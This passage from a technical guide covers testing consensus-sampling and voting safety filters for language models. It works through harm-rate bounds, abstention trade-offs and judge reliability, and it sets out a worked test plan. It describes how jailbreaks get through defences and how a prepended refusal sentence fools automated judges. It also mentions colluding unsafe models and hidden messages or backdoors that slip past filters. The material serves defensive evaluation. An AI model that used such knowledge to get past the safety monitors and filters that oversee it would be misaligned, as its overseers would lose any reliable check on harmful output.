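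With half the models unsafe, the filter achieves a safe rate of 81.5%, compared with about 50% for picking a model at random. The share of answers shown to users that come from safe models also rises, from 72% to 83% in the first setting. None of these figures measures harmful content directly. A harmless answer from an unsafe model counts against the filter even if the safe models support it.

### When the extra risk is not negligible

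Cui and colleagues prove that the harm rate of their method is at most

R × ε + (1 − Z)^R × ρ,

where ε is the average harm rate of the safe models and ρ is the chance that an answer chosen from the buffer is harmful. The first term is the usual limit for consensus sampling. They call the second term negligible because it shrinks exponentially as R grows. But their safety limit also assumes that R is no larger than the number of models, and Z can be tiny for long answers.

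| Chance that a round returns an answer (Z) | 3 rounds | 9 rounds | 33 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.2% | under 0.0001% |
| 10% | 72.9% | 38.7% | 3.1% |
| 1.8% | 94.7% | 84.9% | 54.9% |

With Z at 1.8% and nine rounds, the program has to choose from the buffer for about 85% of queries, and the proof gives no useful limit on ρ. In the experiments, the original method's abstention rate, (1 − Z)^R, averaged between 72% and 83% across the three settings. So the new method probably chose most of its answers from the buffer, where the usual guarantee doesn't apply.

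One variant flips a coin after R failed rounds to decide whether to abstain or choose from the buffer, which halves the number of forced answers. In another, if someone later finds that an answer was unsafe, the program stops using, on similar tasks, the model that gave that answer the highest probability. In simulations, about 90% of the models it flagged were unsafe. This variant could help with visible harms, but not with hidden messages or flaws that nobody notices.

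### Choosing between silence and risk

Whether to force an answer depends on how much worse a harmful answer is than none. In the first setting that Cui and colleagues tested, their method removed abstentions on 71.8% of queries and added unsafe-model answers on 9.3%. If every such answer were harmful, the method would be worthwhile only if a harmful answer were less than about eight times as bad as no answer. Under collusion, that limit falls to about five times. A tool that suggests film titles might meet this condition, but one that recommends drug doses would not.

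Withholding an answer is less of a problem if the query can be referred elsewhere. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) describes a system that has several models deliberate, then either acts on their answer or defers the case for review. A simple version acts only if the leading answer has a combined probability of at least 0.95. This needs no labelled data but gives no assurance about the error rate on new questions. The main version uses conformal prediction, which sets the threshold from labelled examples and guarantees how often, on average, the answers it keeps will include the right one.

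ProbeGuard, a system for medical questions by Wang and colleagues, also sets its threshold from labelled examples. It examines how a group of models reached agreement over several rounds, and abstains when the pattern suggests too high a risk of error. The operator chooses the acceptable error rate among answered questions, and the guarantee of staying within that rate applies separately to different groups of questions. Otherwise, very reliable answers to easy questions could hide a high error rate on hard ones.

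For harms too rare or too well hidden to label, an operator can't set a threshold this way and has to rely on the limit from consensus sampling. It is then safer to abstain or return a prewritten message than to pick the best of the rejected candidates. The operator should also cap retries, because a user who gets no answer will often ask again, and each attempt adds another R rounds to the limit on harm.

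## Testing the finished filter

A filter that abstains on every query delivers no harmful outputs, so the delivered harm rate means little by itself. A test also has to measure how often the filter abstains, how often it refuses harmless requests, how much worse its answers are than the unfiltered model's, and how much extra computation it uses.

### What to measure

*SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 defences on 200 harmful and 250 harmless requests. One defence, Prompt Guard, let no harmful answers through but also refused every harmless request. The paper counted partial refusals of harmless requests as refusals. Tests of an agreement filter should also count abstentions on harmless requests as refusals, since the user gets no answer either way.

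The tester should calculate the harm rate both over all queries and over answered queries only. Suppose an unfiltered model gives harmful answers to 50 of 1,000 queries. With the filter, the model answers only 100 of those queries, and 10 of its answers are harmful. The harm rate over all queries falls from 5% to 1%, so the product does less damage, but the rate among answered queries rises to 10%, so a user who gets an answer has less reason to trust it.

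In the undefended runs by Jaiswal and colleagues, the harm rate across all prompts differed widely from the rate across completed answers. Gemma 3 1B gave harmful answers to 49 of 73 jailbreak prompts, or 67%. But 20 of the prompts timed out, and 92% of the answers it completed were harmful. Qwen3 4B had a harm rate of 0% across all prompts because it completed no answers.

If the model can use tools or store memories, labelling its final answers is not enough. Mia and colleagues found that a check on the final output cut harmful answers to zero under three attacks on an AI agent. But 94% of the agent's plans were still unsafe under one of those attacks, and 96% of its stored memories were unsafe under another.

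### Voting compared with a single check

Jaiswal and colleagues ran the most direct trial of voting as a defence against jailbreaks. They tested five defences, including their majority vote over the labels of three to five samples. They ran each defence on six open models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, using 74 prompts for each combination of defence and model.

Voting let through fewer harmful answers than input filtering, which looks for suspicious phrases in the prompt and left about 42% of answers harmful on Llama 3.2 3B. But voting did worse than having a second model check a single output. On Qwen3 1.7B and DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, voting left about 13% to 15% of answers harmful. Adding safety instructions to the prompt, which adds almost no overhead, brought that share close to zero on both models.

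The trial can't show how much harm voting removed, because the undefended runs used a different, easier set of prompts. Jaiswal and colleagues credit the output check's success to the model's own ability to refuse, but the checker was a separate model, DeepSeek-R1.

Voting on labels requires a judge to label every sample, and the same judge could instead check a single answer. Suppose 30% of samples on a prompt are harmful, and the judge catches 90% of them without flagging any safe ones. A single check passes 73% of answers, of which 4.1% are harmful. If the filter instead draws five samples and returns one labelled safe whenever the majority are, it answers 87% of queries, and the harmful share is still 4.1%. Because the vote answers more often, the share of all queries that get a harmful answer rises from 3.0% to 3.6%. If 80% of samples are harmful, the vote answers less often than the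 single check, and that share falls from 8.0% to 3.9%. In both cases, the vote doesn't change the risk that a delivered answer is harmful, which depends on the judge and the model.

### Comparisons at equal cost

Mia and colleagues compared SmoothLLM, which takes a vote over altered copies of the prompt, with Self-Eval, which checks one output. The first four rows below are for Qwen3.5-4B on ordinary requests, and the last is for Llama 3.1 8B under nine kinds of jailbreak.

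| Measure | No defence | SmoothLLM | Self-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 3.7% | 11.5% | 1.6% |
| Harmless requests refused | 2.4% | 10.0% | 4.4% |
| Answer quality score | 76% | 60% | 73% |
| Seconds per query | 72 | 825 | 73 |
| Jailbreaks that succeeded | 34.0% | 20.0% | 17.8% |

On ordinary requests, SmoothLLM was worse than no defence, perhaps because its random edits disguised harmful words that would otherwise have made the model refuse. Under jailbreaks, the vote and the check performed about equally well, with 90 and 80 successes in 450 tests, a difference that could easily be chance. The better defence varied by attack. SmoothLLM let through 6% of DeepInception attacks and 60% of CodeChameleon attacks, compared with 26% and 22% for Self-Eval.

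This comparison did not control for running time, and SmoothLLM took 11 times as long. It also tested altered prompts, so resampling the unchanged prompt might do better or worse.

The closest comparison at similar compute comes from mathematics. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) compared a checker that examines each step of a proof with a vote among samples, and allowed both to abstain. When both generated about the same amount of text, the checker accepted 105 answers over three runs, of which 92 were right (88%), and the vote accepted 35, of which 29 were right (83%). That gap is too small to show which method is more accurate, and at another setting the vote was right on 37 of 39.

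The comparison also depended on how computation was measured. The checker wrote about as much text as eight samples, but it also read a lot of text. If that reading is counted, the checker used as much computation as 19 samples. A developer should therefore compare methods at equal total computation or equal time, and report which was used.

*Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) uses a design worth copying. It draws four samples per problem once and gives the same four to every selection method, so no method wins by getting luckier samples. As its title suggests, the advantage of checking depends on the checker being stronger than the model it checks.

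### How labels mislead

A test with thousands of outputs usually relies on automated judges, and the choice of judge can greatly change the result. Precision and recall describe a judge's accuracy. Precision is the share of the outputs the judge flags that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful outputs that it flags.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with human labels on 596 outputs. The precision and recall figures imply these harm rates for the same outputs:

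| Who judged | Precision | Recall | Outputs called harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (majority of three) | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94% | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 89% | 6% | 3% |

The three general-purpose models were small, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so stronger judges would probably do better. Adding one sentence of refusal before the harmful text reversed 39% to 88% of the three models' correct "harmful" verdicts, compared with 0.4% for the HarmBench classifier, a model trained for this task. This matters because a filter that picks the most typical sample can favour answers that open with a refusal and then give harmful text.

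Gao suggests correcting a reported harm rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision. This doesn't account for harm the judge missed, and it can fail badly after a filter has made harm rare. The HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the safe outputs in Gao's data. If it did the same on a filter that delivers harm on 1% of queries, it would flag about 17% of outputs, and only 6% of those flags would be right. Multiplying by the old precision of 84% would give a harm rate of 14% instead of 1%. Having people read every flagged output is safer.

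Requiring several judges to agree can reduce false alarms. *The Cost of Thinking* (Yang, 2026) compared detection methods on 1,440 human-labelled outputs. Searching for stock refusal phrases had a precision of 60%. Single judges caught nearly all the harmful outputs but also flagged many safe ones. When three judges all flagged an output, they were almost always right.

Requiring judges to agree unanimously that an output is harmful can miss more harm than relying on any one of them. If each of three judges independently catches 95% of harmful outputs, all three will flag only 86% of them. Yang's rule treats an output as safe if one judge calls it safe, which is lenient for a safety test. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) uses the opposite rule for database code, accepting an output only if every judge approves it. People testing a filter should read any output that at least one judge flags.

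Judges can also agree and be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 outputs that an automated judge had already flagged, mostly from jailbreak attempts. People considered only about 22% of them harmful. On a balanced subset, four other judges did little better than chance, and for some types of request they were almost unanimous but usually wrong. This test was harder than usual because one judge had already flagged every output. In a more ordinary sample of 500 responses, *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) found that the majority verdict of five large models matched the human consensus 92.2% of the time.

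Specialist subjects need expert labels. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for ways to hide high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the request is for help with deception, but a general safety model may not recognise this. The researchers discarded training examples on which three models all chose different categories. A tester shouldn't discard such examples, because disputed outputs may be the ones the filter gets wrong.

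A small set of human labels can show whether a judge is reliable on the product's own outputs. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a person labelled 185 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample included extra unsafe responses so that there were enough to measure how many the judge missed.

### What a clean result proves

For a filter with a delivered harm rate of q, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent queries is again (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives an upper limit of

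1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

With 30 clean queries, the limit is about 10%. The usual two-sided 95% interval is slightly more cautious and extends to nearly 12%.

In the trial by Jaiswal and colleagues, a score of 0% on 74 prompts is compatible with a true harmful-answer rate of about 4%. Ten harmful answers out of 74 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 23%.

If the judge catches only a share r of harmful outputs, the limit rises to 3/(nr). When r is 90%, a tester needs about 3,330 clean queries instead of 3,000 to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

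The test prompts must also differ from one another. If one prompt in 100 always produces harm, a test with 100 randomly drawn prompts has a 37% chance of missing all such prompts, even if it runs each prompt a thousand times.

### Persistent users

A low harm rate per attempt may not protect against a user who keeps trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer past the filter, a user who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one. To keep that chance below 5%, the harm rate per attempt must be no more than about 0.05%.

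This calculation assumes that every harmful request succeeds at the same rate. If one request in 100 always succeeded and the others never did, repeating a request would not help the user, so the tester has to measure how the rate varies between requests.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose a way to predict the result of many attempts from a smaller number. They fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, to the harm rates of individual requests. If a share A of requests have produced harm within n attempts, the predicted share after N attempts is

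1 − (1 − A) × (n/N)^α,

where α comes from the fitted curve. For example, if 60% of requests have produced harm within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 84% will have done so within 1,000.

Across three attacks, two models and two judges, one method used 100 attempts per request to predict the share of requests that would produce a harmful output within 1,000 attempts. Its average error was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 points when each request's observed rate was used directly. The simpler method assigns a rate of zero to any request that was safe in the first 100 attempts, so it predicts that the request will stay safe however many more attempts are made.

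Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can change with repetition. On the first attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the prompt's letters worked less often than a trained attack, but by the fifteenth attempt they worked more often. Similarly, a filter that does better than another in a single-attempt test could do worse against users who keep trying.

### A worked test plan

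Suppose a company wants to add a five-sample agreement filter to a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. Before testing, it fixes the model, temperature, matching rule and voting threshold, and collects requests that it didn't use to develop the filter.

It first checks the automated judge on 200 outputs that pharmacists have confirmed as harmful. If the judge misses no more than 12, its recall is very likely above 90%. Pharmacists then read everything the judge flags during the test. The last column gives 95% confidence limits, adjusted for a recall of 90%.

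| Test | Size | Passes if | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries, one run each | 3,500 | No harmful answers | Harm on under 0.1% of queries |
| Abstentions on the same queries | 3,500 | At most 320 | Abstains on under 10% |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous | 400 | At most 29 refused or unanswered | Under 10% wrongly refused |
| Harmful requests, including jailbreaks, one run each | 700 | No harmful answers | Harm on under 0.5% of such requests |
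| Harmful requests, 100 runs each | 120 | No request produces harm in any run | Under 3% of requests give way to a persistent user |
| Filtered and unfiltered answers, compared blind | 300 pairs | At most 20 filtered answers clearly worse | Under 10% clearly worse |

If the filter passes the abstention test, it has answered at least 3,180 ordinary queries. If none of those answers is harmful, the upper limit on the rate of harm among answered queries is also about 0.1%. The whole plan takes 16,600 runs, or 83,000 samples, mostly for the test of persistent users.

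A test that allows no harmful answers will reject some good filters. A filter that lets through harmful answers to only 0.02% of ordinary queries would fail this test about 47% of the time. If the company instead plans a test of 8,700 queries and allows up to three harmful answers, the test sets the same 0.1% limit, and that filter would pass 93% of the time. The company must choose between the two tests in advance, because extending a failed test until it passes would make the limit meaningless.

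If the filter is meant to stop hidden messages or backdoors, the company also has to test it with planted examples, because a judge can't label harm it can't detect. The company could tamper with one model in the panel and count how often the planted output gets through the filter.

The company runs a single output check through the same tests with the same computing budget. It accepts the agreement filter only if the filter passes every test and the output check either fails a test or wrongly refuses harmless requests more often than the filter does. If a filter fails and the company changes it, the company must test the new version on fresh requests.
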